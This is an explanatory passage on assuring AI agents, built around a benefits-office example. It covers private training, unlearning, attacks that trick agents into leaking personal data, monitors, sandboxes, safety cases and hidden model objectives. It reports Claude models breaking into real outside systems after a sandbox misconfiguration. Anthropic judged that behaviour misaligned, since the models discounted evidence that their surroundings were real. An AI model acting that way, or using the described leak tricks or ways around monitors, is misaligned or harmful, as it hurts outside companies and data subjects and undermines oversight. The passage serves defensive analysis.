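| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 75% |

These upper bounds hold even for an attacker who knows all the other records, and real attacks usually fall well short of them. A model trained with ε = 8 may leak very little in practice, but the guarantee is too weak to prove this.

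To train a network privately, developers calculate separately how each example would change the parameters. They shrink any change above a fixed size down to that size, add the changes together, and add enough random noise to mask any single example's contribution. Very large batches help because the same noise then matters less. Papernot's team instead had models vote, much as in the voting defence against poisoning, and added noise to the vote count. The noise hides the one vote that a single record can change but rarely alters the answer when nearly all the models agree.

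Google's VaultGemma, with a billion parameters, was the largest open language model trained privately from the start when it appeared in September 2025, and it still seems to be a year later. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), it scored 11.2% on the TriviaQA general-knowledge test, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, the scores were 39.1% and 61.0%. Privacy may not account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma used an older training recipe. Its developers say its overall performance is comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

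In return, a search of about a million samples found no memorised text. By the rule of three, this result alone is compatible with a memorisation rate of up to about 3 in a million, so the mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence.

Private training also makes models state more falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products that did not exist when its developers first trained it. When the model wrote about these AI topics, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% after private fine-tuning with ε = 16, and 31.6% with ε = 8. Before any fine-tuning the figure was 32.9%, so at ε = 8 the model had apparently learned nothing useful about them. It made up facts in place of those it had failed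 to learn. An office that trained its agent this way might find it inventing details of rarely used rules.

### A secret repeated in many records

Differential privacy protects whatever the developers count as one record. If a fact appears in k records, the privacy-loss limit for all of them together is kε. With ε = 2 and each letter counted as one record, four letters that mention the same diagnosis raise the limit to 8 and an attacker's maximum accuracy from 88% to 99.97%.

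Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma* that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. A privately trained model can therefore learn that Paris is the capital of France, but it can also learn a claimant's secret if she repeats it in enough letters. Even copies of one document weaken the protection. VaultGemma's developers included some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate record.

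The office could instead treat everything from one claimant as a single record, which Sinha and McKenna recommend when data clearly belong to particular people. Training would then need more noise or data from more claimants. The guarantee would also not cover what other people write about her if the office files it under their names, as it has with letters from her daughter and her doctor.

### Removing data after training

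Developers need to verify that data has been removed from a model, partly because European law gives people a right to have their data erased (Ribero, 2026, *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*). The surest way to remove data is to retrain the model without it, but this can cost as much as the original training. Unlearning methods try to get the same result by adjusting the existing model. A simple approach trains the model to have a high loss on the unwanted text while keeping its other answers unchanged.

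A model can stop producing a text while still storing it. *PrivUn* (2026) criticises common benchmarks for checking only the model's answers, because an attacker can restore forgotten material by fine-tuning the model on a few of the original samples, or sometimes just by putting samples in the prompt.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses a stricter test. Researchers remove a set of facts, retrain the model on 80% of them, and ask about the other 20%. They choose the two groups so that one reveals as little as possible about the other. If the model's answers about the 20% improve sharply, the knowledge was probably still in the model. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that current methods mostly obscure knowledge instead of removing it. In one case it describes, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous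 knowledge that researchers had tried to remove.

The office would therefore do better to keep claimants' files out of training. The agent can look up files in a database when it needs them, and the office can delete a file from the database in the ordinary way.

### What an agent reveals while working

Keeping files in a database protects them from extraction, but the agent still has to decide what to tell whom. *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* (Mireshghallah, 2025) reports that leakage rose from 0% to 20% over 50 queries when models had access to a persistent store of data.

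An outsider can obtain private information without a prompt injection, by making a disclosure look like ordinary work. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested agents that were instructed to check the identity of anyone requesting information and to obtain the data subject's consent. In one attack, the outsider shared a document and asked the agent to fill in its section. In another, the outsider mixed true and false records and asked the agent to clean up the list. At the benefits office, a man could send five possible addresses for his former wife and ask the agent to delete the wrong ones. The agent would reveal her address by leaving it in the list, without ever writing it. A third attack made the request through one channel and collected the information through another.

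These attacks obtained 44% to 76% of the private items, compared with 2% to 3% for the attacks the instructions were designed to stop. The consent check was strict, but it ran only if the model recognised a request for information.

With information-flow control, ordinary software makes this decision instead of the model. The software labels each piece of data with the people who may read it, and anything derived from several pieces may go only to people on all their labels. If Ana and the officers may read Ana's file, and Ben and the officers may read Ben's, then a text based on both files may go only to the officers. The software would block the agent from sending that text to Ana, whereas a limit on addresses alone would not.

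A language model can draw on anything in its input, so the software has to treat each output as depending on all of it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that labels passed through model calls quickly become too restrictive. After the agent had read twenty claimants' files, it could not write to any of the claimants. Starting afresh with each claim solves that problem, but even a single claim mixes private data with outside text. The agent has to read a letter that anyone could have written, compare it with a confidential file, and send a reply. It could not do this under a rule that kept private data away from outside text, or one that stopped it from acting after it had read outside text.

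*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES system, which reduces this conflict. Like CaMeL, FIDES uses a second model, without tools, to read restricted text and answer the main model's queries in a fixed format, such as yes or no. With its rules on, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in the AgentDojo benchmark. It also completed 8% more tasks than a simpler agent under the same rules when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

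Even short answers reveal information, and twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one value among a million. Some replies have to disclose private facts. If the office rejects Ana's claim because her partner earns too much, a letter explaining the decision reveals something about his income. Labels can show that the letter depends on his file, but someone has to decide whether the law allows the office to send it.

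Shim and colleagues' defence handles such decisions with a separate language model, which compares the draft with the protected records but does not see the conversation. Ordinary software checks every attempt to write or share something, whether or not the agent considers it a disclosure. Leakage fell to between 0% and 3.3%. The agent completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of the other defences, which is a small loss for so large a reduction in leakage. But the experiments excluded prompt injection, and the final comparison still depends on a model's judgment, so the office would need other safeguards too.

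### Copying the model

Every answer an agent gives could help to train a copy of it, even if the agent never discloses a file. For simple models, the copy can be exact. If a program calculates payments as a weighted sum of 20 figures plus a fixed amount, 21 well-chosen queries reveal the whole formula. Nobody can recover a large language model's parameters this easily, but a developer can imitate much of its behaviour by training another model on its outputs, a technique called distillation.

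A thief who steals a model's parameters can fine-tune it or search for attacks without any limit on queries. The defence is mostly conventional computer security, helped by the size of the files. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each occupy a terabyte, which would take more than 11 days to copy out through a connection limited to one megabyte per second. Such a limit doesn't prevent distillation, which requires only the model's text output.

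In September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They allege that the six companies have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024, partly through resellers that hid who was sending the queries. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to its scale, the breach of the American companies' terms of use and the evasion of their safeguards.

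U.S. agencies call distillation the "core" of six Chinese AI companies' development strategy. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, neither the agencies' advisory nor Anthropic's separate figures on campaigns against Claude measure how much China's AI sector as a whole depends on distillation.

Billions of tokens are a tiny share of the trillions used in pretraining, although carefully chosen answers from a stronger model can be far more useful per token than web text. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. This discrepancy doesn't refute the general accusation, but it is a reason to be cautious about the details.

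The agencies recommend looking for unusual patterns of use, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Altered answers could harm honest customers whom the provider flags by mistake. For example, a benefits office that sends a model thousands of similar letters through an automated system might look like a distiller. The office could then receive worse answers than it did in testing, and nobody would tell it why.

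## Keeping a running system within limits

Proofs, tests and defences all leave some failures undiscovered. When engineers cannot verify a component, they can limit the damage by surrounding it with simpler parts that they can verify. These parts monitor the component in use and take over before it causes harm. Engineers call this run-time assurance.

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and ended the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote et al., *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

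The pilot served as the primary controller, the part of the system that does the job well most of the time but that nobody can verify. A monitor repeatedly predicted the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover at that moment. A fallback controller could carry out one fixed manoeuvre, levelling the wings and pulling up at five times the force of gravity. A switching rule handed control to the fallback when the predicted path came too close to the terrain on a stored map, and returned it to the pilot once the aircraft was clear.

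The same arrangement works with a neural network in the pilot's place. Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the fallback and the switching rule, and the guarantee then holds whatever the primary controller does. Developers can therefore retrain the network without repeating the proof. An aviation standard from ASTM allows run-time assurance to replace or supplement the usual assurance of a design.

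In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the US Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*.

### A limit, a fallback and enough time

A monitor has to keep a system in the states from which its fallback can still prevent a violation, which are a smaller set than the states that satisfy the limit. If a vehicle must never hit an object ahead, a monitor that waits for a collision is useless, and one that acts just before may be too late. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit it yet, but no controller can stop the car in time.

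If the fallback is full braking, those states satisfy

*d > vt + v²/2a,*

where d is the distance to the object, v the speed, a the deceleration, and t the delay before the brakes act, including the time between checks. At 60 km/h, with a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.35 seconds, the right-hand side is about 29 metres. The learned software stays in control while the road is clear for more than 29 metres, and the monitor brakes when it is not.

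The guarantee depends on these numbers being right. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the vehicle at only 4 metres per second squared, it hits a stationary object at about 35 km/h. If engineers assumed ice everywhere, the monitor would brake for anything within 98 metres, which would make the vehicle unusable in a city.

Auto GCAS had the same conflict between safety and unwanted interventions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The designers decided from the results that the system should intervene no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a recovery would work. They ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot had said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

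A gentler design uses a filter that changes the primary controller's command as little as possible instead of replacing it. If the controller commands an acceleration that would take the system out of the safe states, the filter finds the closest acceleration that would keep it in them. This avoids sudden braking, but the filter takes more computation than a switch and is harder to verify.

The fallback must also end in a safe state. A car can stop, an aeroplane can circle and a spacecraft can stay in a suitable orbit. In other settings, reaching a safe state is itself hard. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no GPS. If it loses its signal, it has to retrace its path past rock walls and land, so its engineers had to analyse the hazards of the fallback as well as the mission.

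A fallback can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground if it activated after the navigation system failed, so it does not activate when a system it depends on has failed.

The F-16's monitor has a large advantage over a car's because maps show where hills are but not where pedestrians are. If the car's monitor relied on the obstacle detector's camera network, it would miss any pedestrian the network missed, so engineers would give it a radar instead. Zheng and colleagues note that software still cannot monitor every property that matters, because some depend on hidden states or future events and others take too long to compute.

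### Detecting when a component is out of its depth

A monitor can act earlier if it can detect that the network's answers have become unreliable. One method, novelty detection, compares the list of numbers that represents a new image inside the network with the lists for the training images. If the new list is far from all the others, the software flags the image as unfamiliar.

The National Academies committee warns that measuring an object's distance from familiar ones reveals that it is new only if the network has learned features that distinguish them. A network that represents a fallen tree trunk the same way as a shadow will treat the trunk as familiar, however carefully the software measures the distance. More varied training images may help, but the committee says that estimating how many kinds of object are missing from the training data is an open problem.

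Another method uses the confidence level the network outputs with each answer. A network is calibrated if 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Developers can often correct an overconfident network by dividing its raw scores by a single number, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. With two possible labels, a score difference of 4 gives a confidence of 98%, and a temperature of 2 reduces this to 88%. Setting one number takes few examples, so engineers can readjust the temperature in service if they learn the right answers soon enough.

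Conformal prediction, described earlier for sets of labels, can also guarantee a margin of error for a number, without assuming anything about how the network works. Suppose the detector estimates the distance to each pedestrian. Engineers take 999 examples that they did not use in training, measure the error in each estimate, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. The 990th error, say 2 metres, becomes the margin q. For a new pedestrian,

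*Pr[true distance is within q of the estimate] ≥ 99%.*

If the new example comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 99% chance of being among the first 990. In general, for n examples and an allowed miss rate α, q is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

The 99% is an average over conditions, so it changes when the mix of conditions changes, as the detector's miss rate did in December. If the margin covers 80% of cases at dusk and every case at other times, coverage falls from 99% to 94% when dusk driving rises from 5% to 30% of the total. A separate margin for dusk would fix this, but engineers cannot calculate one for a condition missing from their examples. If fog is missing and doubles every error, and the errors follow a bell curve, coverage in fog falls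 from 99% to about 80%, while the system still reports 99%.

The margin also applies only to pedestrians the network has detected. No general method exists for more complex predictions. The committee notes that developers often use a bell curve to describe uncertainty about such predictions, which can fit badly. For a cyclist who will turn either left or right, a bell curve would put the most likely position straight ahead.

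These signals therefore work better as an extra reason for caution than as the main limit. Zheng and colleagues suggest that rising uncertainty should first tighten the operating limits, then block particular actions, and finally hand control to the fallback. For example, a vehicle could slow down as its distance estimates became less certain, which would shorten its stopping distance.

### Putting limits around the benefits-office agent

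The parts of run-time assurance have counterparts in an office:

| Part | F-16 | Vehicle | Benefits-office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | Pilot | Learned driving software | Language model |
| Monitor | Compares the recovery path with a terrain map | Compares the radar distance with the stopping distance | Checks each action before it takes effect |
| Fallback | Level the wings and pull up | Brake | Hold the action for an officer |
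| Time available | Seconds | Seconds or less | Minutes to days |

Permissions are the simplest limit. If an agent processes claims, the database can give it access to one claimant's file at a time and withdraw that access when the claim is closed. The database can also cap the number of records the agent changes in an hour, which limits the damage from a fault that affects every claim before someone notices it.

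A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The office's sandbox could let the agent open attachments and run calculations but block connections to anything outside the office's own systems. DARPA wants sandboxes designed on the assumption that the agent inside may be untrustworthy, and considers building provably secure ones a research problem.

The office can let the agent make permitted changes to a record at once if the database keeps the old values, because an officer can reverse the changes. Letters with sensitive contents should wait for approval, because the office cannot recall a letter once the claimant has read it. DARPA similarly proposes requiring advance approval only for high-stakes actions and using monitors and random audits to check the rest afterwards, since checking every action in advance would be too slow.

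Holding an action isn't always safe, though. If the agent proposes a change to a family's payment and the case waits two weeks for an officer, the family may be unable to pay its rent. The fallback should be to keep paying the last amount an officer approved. The office may overpay as a result, but it can usually recover the money later.

### When almost every alarm is false

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

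If b is the share of actions that are harmful, s the share of those that the monitor catches, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).*

When b is one in 10,000, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Perfect detection would add only five correct alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag at most about one harmless action in 10,500.

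The monitor is still very useful. Officers would expect to find 95 harmful actions by checking its alarms, but only one by checking 10,000 actions at random. At two minutes per alarm, however, one officer would need about nine weeks to check them all and would spend almost all of that time on harmless actions.

People also miss things more often when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Harmful actions would be about as rare among the agent's alarms as tools were in the 1% case. If the officers reviewing those alarms also missed 30% of the harmful actions among them, they would stop about 67 of the 100 harmful actions. Trained officers with clear evidence might do better than volunteers searching pictures,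 but the office would have to measure this, for example by adding known harmful cases to the queue.

False alarms can also make people stop relying on a monitor, as the F-16 pilot predicted. Hobbs and colleagues report that people tend to assume at first that a machine is perfect, then quickly lose trust when it makes errors. Test pilots trusted Auto GCAS more when they knew it was 98% reliable.

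A second monitor could check the first one's alarms. If it kept 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones, officers would have about 585 alarms to review, 85 or 86 of them real. This assumes the two monitors make independent errors, but an unusual but legitimate claim would probably trigger both.

The office can do better by monitoring fewer actions. Suppose 20,000 of the million actions cannot be undone, including 80 of the harmful ones. If the same monitor checked only those 20,000, it would raise about 275 alarms, and 76 of them, more than one in four, would be for harmful actions. The other 20 harmful actions would go ahead, but officers could reverse them once an audit or a complaint revealed them.

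### Limits that failed in 2026

Waymo's driverless cars entered freeway construction zones at least 13 times in the spring of 2026. In the first six cases that Waymo reviewed, the cars drove past signs marking a ramp as closed, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*. Waymo restricted freeway driving and decided in June to recall the cars for a software change. It told NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that the cars had failed to recognise a construction zone or had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards.

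The changes did not solve the problem. In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were blocking traffic on Interstate 280 (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). The state barred Waymo's cars from its freeways on 11 November. Waymo later recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (figure from Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

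Waymo says the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they do not change its injury record. For the same reason, a monitor that checked only for imminent collisions might not have detected them. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing run-time filters mainly check whether the next manoeuvre is safe. It proposes also checking whether a command will keep the vehicle out of restricted areas and let it finish its journey.

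That would help only if the monitor knew where the restricted areas were. Cones and signs mark the edge of a construction zone, so learned perception has to find the limit before other software can enforce it. The state's ban is much easier to check, because software can compare the car's position with a map of freeways, but it rules out every freeway trip. If road agencies published the coordinates of each closure, the limit could be narrower, but a monitor using them would miss unreported closures. The report to NHTSA also describes a conflict between two limits, since a car may have to enter a closed lane to avoid a hazard. A switching rule has to specify which limit takes priority.

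The other failure involved sandboxes. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

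Letting the models attack whatever they could reach was reasonable only if the sandbox was closed. Once it was open, the instruction to attack applied to real companies, and the main remaining safeguard was the models' own judgment. Testers can check for this fault with a small program inside the sandbox that tries to contact an outside address before and during each test, and ends the test if it succeeds. Auto GCAS similarly checks the systems it depends on. The sandbox program tries only the routes its author thought of, so testers also need a second barrier configured independently of the first, such as a separate firewall that blocks all outgoing traffic by default.

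### Certifying systems in stages

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed a path to certifying systems that contain large general-purpose models. They argue that researchers should start with what they can check independently and expand it over time, instead of trying to verify ever larger models.

The first stage covers tasks where software can check the answer, such as translating code or writing a formal specification, and also small components that guard a larger model. The second combines such parts into whole systems. Each part has a contract stating what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs, so engineers can replace one part and recheck only the contracts it affects. In the third stage, a complete autonomous system runs with a monitor and a verified fallback, and its certificate depends on both tests done beforehand and records from use. The last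 stage is direct verification of the large models, starting with smaller or specialised ones.

The order makes sense because a powerful model can do useful work before anyone knows how to verify it. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority, meaning that the model may propose anything but its proposals take effect only within verified limits. The staged order also gives regulators a clear question to ask about each stage: which claims can someone other than the developer check?

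However, the third stage depends on a simple controller that can keep the system safe, and some systems have no such controller. Stopping a car in a freeway lane may cause a crash, and reaching the hard shoulder through traffic requires the same perception that may have just failed. At the benefits office, no simple program can decide whether an illness qualifies someone for a disability payment, so the fallback has to be an officer.

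Officers are a good fallback only if there are enough of them. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 claims a month and an officer can decide 200. If the agent passes on 5% of claims, three officers can deal with them. If a change in the law makes the agent unreliable on every claim, the office needs 50 officers. By then it may have let most of its officers go, and those who remain may be out of practice. A certificate should therefore limit the agent's workload to what the office could take over, and require regular trials of the handover, much as hospitals test their backup generators.

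When even that is impossible, limits can reduce the harm from a wrong decision but cannot prevent it. Confidence in the system must then rest on direct evidence about the model's decisions, which the proposal leaves until last.

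## Judging whether the evidence adds up

The benefits office now has trial records, attack reports and proofs about some of its software, and its managers must decide whether these justify switching the agent on. Engineers set out the reasoning for such a decision in an assurance case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is true or false, evidence as what establishes facts that people can trust, and an argument as the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. A careful case also lists its assumptions, which nobody has shown to be true but which must be true for the case to hold.

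The office's main claim might be that the agent is safe and secure enough to handle housing claims there for the next year, provided that an officer signs every rejection. Five claims could support it.

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes serious errors on at most 3 claims in 100,000 | A trial on 100,000 real claims with no serious errors | Next year's claims resemble those in the trial |
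| A command hidden in a letter cannot start an action outside the approved procedures | Proofs about the software that runs the procedures, and tests by adaptive attackers | The agent has no other way to act |
| Claimants' details reach only people entitled to them | Tests of the software that checks each message against the labels on the files | The labels are correct |
| Officers can reverse a wrong decision before it does serious harm | Timed trials of the handover | The office keeps enough trained officers |
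| The office will notice if the agent's behaviour changes | A fixed set of cases that staff run every week | The supplier reports every update to the model |

The argument is that each hazard on the office's list falls under one of these claims, so if all five are true, no listed hazard remains a serious threat. This works only if the list is complete, which the case needs to include as a sixth claim.

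The assumption about the supplier is doubtful because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a supplier may update a language model without notice. The office's case would then describe an agent it no longer runs. They also note that developers often have to argue that a new system is no worse than an old one that nobody ever certified. To argue that the agent makes fewer errors than its officers, the office would first have to find out how many errors the officers make.

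### Adding up the doubts

Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in each of the five claims. If the claims are independent, their confidence that all five are true is

*0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.*

Reviewers seldom know whether claims are independent. In the worst case, the situations in which each claim fails never overlap, so the doubts simply add up. If *dᵢ* is the doubt about claim *i*, then

*Pr[all the claims are true] ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).*

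If reviewers are 95% confident in each of five claims, the guaranteed confidence that all five are true is 75%. In the best case, where the claims all hold or all fail together, it is 95%. Adding the sixth claim at 95% lowers the guaranteed confidence to 70% and the figure for independent claims to 74%. With twenty claims at 95%, the guaranteed confidence is zero. To guarantee 95% for the original five, reviewers would need to be 99% confident in each.

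These figures are lower bounds for the main claim, because it may be true even if a supporting claim is false. For example, the agent might make more errors than the office believes, but officers might still reverse them all in time.

Dependence matters much more when one safeguard backs up another. If either of two safeguards would be enough, and reviewers are 95% confident in each, they can be 99.75% confident that at least one works, provided the two are independent. If they don't know how the safeguards are related, they can be only 95% confident. Their doubt rises twentyfold, from 0.25% to 5%, whereas for the five claims it rose only from 23% to 25%. Reviewers with limited time should therefore look first for causes that could defeat two safeguards at once.

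### Arguing for what one already believes

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, which reported in 2009, found that the people responsible had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. They had treated the safety case as paperwork, and it left out the danger of fuel leaking near a very hot pipe.

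Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in a 2011 paper that safety cases encourage this mistake. People arguing that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Her objection also applies to the benefits office, where a team that has spent two years building the agent has to decide which of its errors in the trial were "serious". The first claim in the table depends on those decisions.

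Defenders of assurance cases reply that a case can include a search for its own faults. They ask reviewers to look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. One defeater for the office's trial is that officers and the agent may have made the same errors. Another is that the law on housing benefit changes in January.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby built this search into their method, Assurance 2.0. They want each step of the argument to be logically valid, so that the main claim must be true if everything beneath it is. Any uncertainty must then be stated openly as doubt about a particular claim or piece of evidence. Reviewers record every defeater and how the developers answered it, and whoever approves the system must explicitly accept the remaining doubts.

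The method also asks how well each piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. One measure is the ratio

*Pr[evidence | claim true] / Pr[evidence | claim false].*

An agent that makes a serious error on one claim in a million has a 90% chance of processing 100,000 claims without a serious error. For an agent that makes one on every 10,000 claims, the chance is about 0.005%. A trial of that length with no serious errors is therefore about 20,000 times as likely with the first agent as with the second. A certificate that the developers attended a safety course would be about as likely with either agent, so it adds almost no evidence about which one is being assessed.

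This answers much of Leveson's objection, because a reviewer who must estimate how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false can't look only for support. It doesn't help with defeaters that nobody thinks of. Independent reviewers may think of more, but only if they examine the case carefully. QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, and Haddon-Cave criticised the company for approving work it had not properly checked.

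### Checklists and the standards for cars and aircraft

With a fixed standard or checklist, developers know what to do and assessors know what to look for. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a process of this kind for outside assessors. The assessors interview everyone involved, from managers to the people the system affects, and score the project against a table of good practice for each stage of its life. The researchers tried the process on a company's document-tagging tool and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which is close to the benefits office's situation. They found it could identify problems specific to each system.

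A checklist makes systems easier to compare and requires less expertise from each assessor, but someone must first have shown that the items on it make a system safer. Kim and colleagues did not try to establish a causal link between good process and good results, which they say would take long studies across many fields. An office that uses a language model to judge disability claims should use a checklist for access passwords, backups and the deletion of old files, because engineers have decades of experience with these. To show that the model can judge claims, the office needs an argument about its own circumstances, because nobody yet knows what a checklist for that should contain.

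Standards for learned components in vehicles combine the two. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles published in December 2024, calls for manufacturers to derive safety requirements for the AI component, control the quality of its data, analyse how it could fail, test it and monitor it in use. They must also tie the results together in an assurance argument. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case and lists the topics it has to address, which makes it harder to leave out an awkward subject.

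The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 on what it calls learning assurance. Under this guidance, developers should define the operational domain of the learned component, show that the data represent that domain, keep the test data separate, and check that the network behaves the same way after they convert it to run on aircraft hardware. The guidance covers systems that assist or work with a crew, but excludes systems that keep learning in service.

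None of these documents sets an error rate that every network must achieve. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed an architect of driver-assistance systems whose target is one failure in 100 million hours. That rate is far too low to demonstrate by road testing alone, so a manufacturer has to combine several kinds of evidence. The standards mostly specify which kinds.

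### Whether good behaviour can rule out a hidden objective

Engineers can at least say what a failure of the obstacle detector would look like. Developers of the most capable language models also want to claim that a model has no hidden objective, meaning an aim it pursues and conceals. Seth and Sankarapu (May 2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no test of behaviour can establish this.

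Their argument starts from the premise that laws and official guidelines now call for such claims. They examined 21 documents, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53, and found that many presume evidence about hidden objectives or loss of control. This premise is the weakest step in the argument, partly because they checked only four of the 21 documents against the original text. They also accept that a developer can often comply by documenting its own tests, and a law that requires a company to report its assessment doesn't necessarily require proof.

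The next premise is that assessors rely mainly on a model's outputs, whereas a hidden objective is internal to the model. A model that hides its objective during every test produces the same results as a model that never had one. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that clean test results cannot set an upper limit on the probability of a hidden objective. They accept that tests are sufficient for other claims, such as showing that a model has a certain ability or measuring its bias.

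The conclusion follows if concealment is perfect. Suppose assessors start with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden objective, and such a model would get through all their tests undetected with probability *q*. If a model without a hidden objective always passes, the suspicion after a clean record is

*0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9).*

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous property, and that a model without it always passes the tests. Let *q* be the probability that a model with the property conceals it and passes. If *q* = 1, the probability that a model that passes has the property is still 10%, so the tests provide no evidence. If *q* = 0.1, the probability falls to about 1%. Behavioural tests can therefore provide evidence that the property is absent, but only when combined with a claim about how well the model can conceal it.

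Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case on misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, by claiming that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Several later claims rely on this one to interpret the lack of observed misconduct as reassuring. The report lists among its limitations that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

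Estimating *q* is difficult because a model that can hide an objective might also hide how well it can hide things. Anthropic draws on experience with earlier models and on experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave. The earlier models were less capable, so they were presumably worse at concealment. The experiments show whether testers can catch the deliberately trained models, but these may be easier to catch than a model that came to misbehave by accident.

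Seth and Sankarapu answer several objections, including that aviation and medicine already manage with test results and safety cases. They reply that physics and chemistry limit how an aircraft or a drug can fail, and that nobody has comparable limits for a leading AI model. Their reply is persuasive for hidden objectives but less so for ordinary errors, which testers can count in a language model as in any other system.

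Another objection is that developers should contain a model so that it cannot do serious harm whatever its objectives are. Seth and Sankarapu reply that containment doesn't address the question in the laws, which is about the model's objectives. That is true, but the office mostly cares about the harm. If ordinary software prevents the agent from sending a file to a stranger, the office doesn't need to know whether the agent would try to. It needs to know about the agent's objectives only for decisions that no simple limit can check.

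### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal calculations. If they could recognise a hidden objective there, a model could no longer avoid detection by keeping the objective out of its output.

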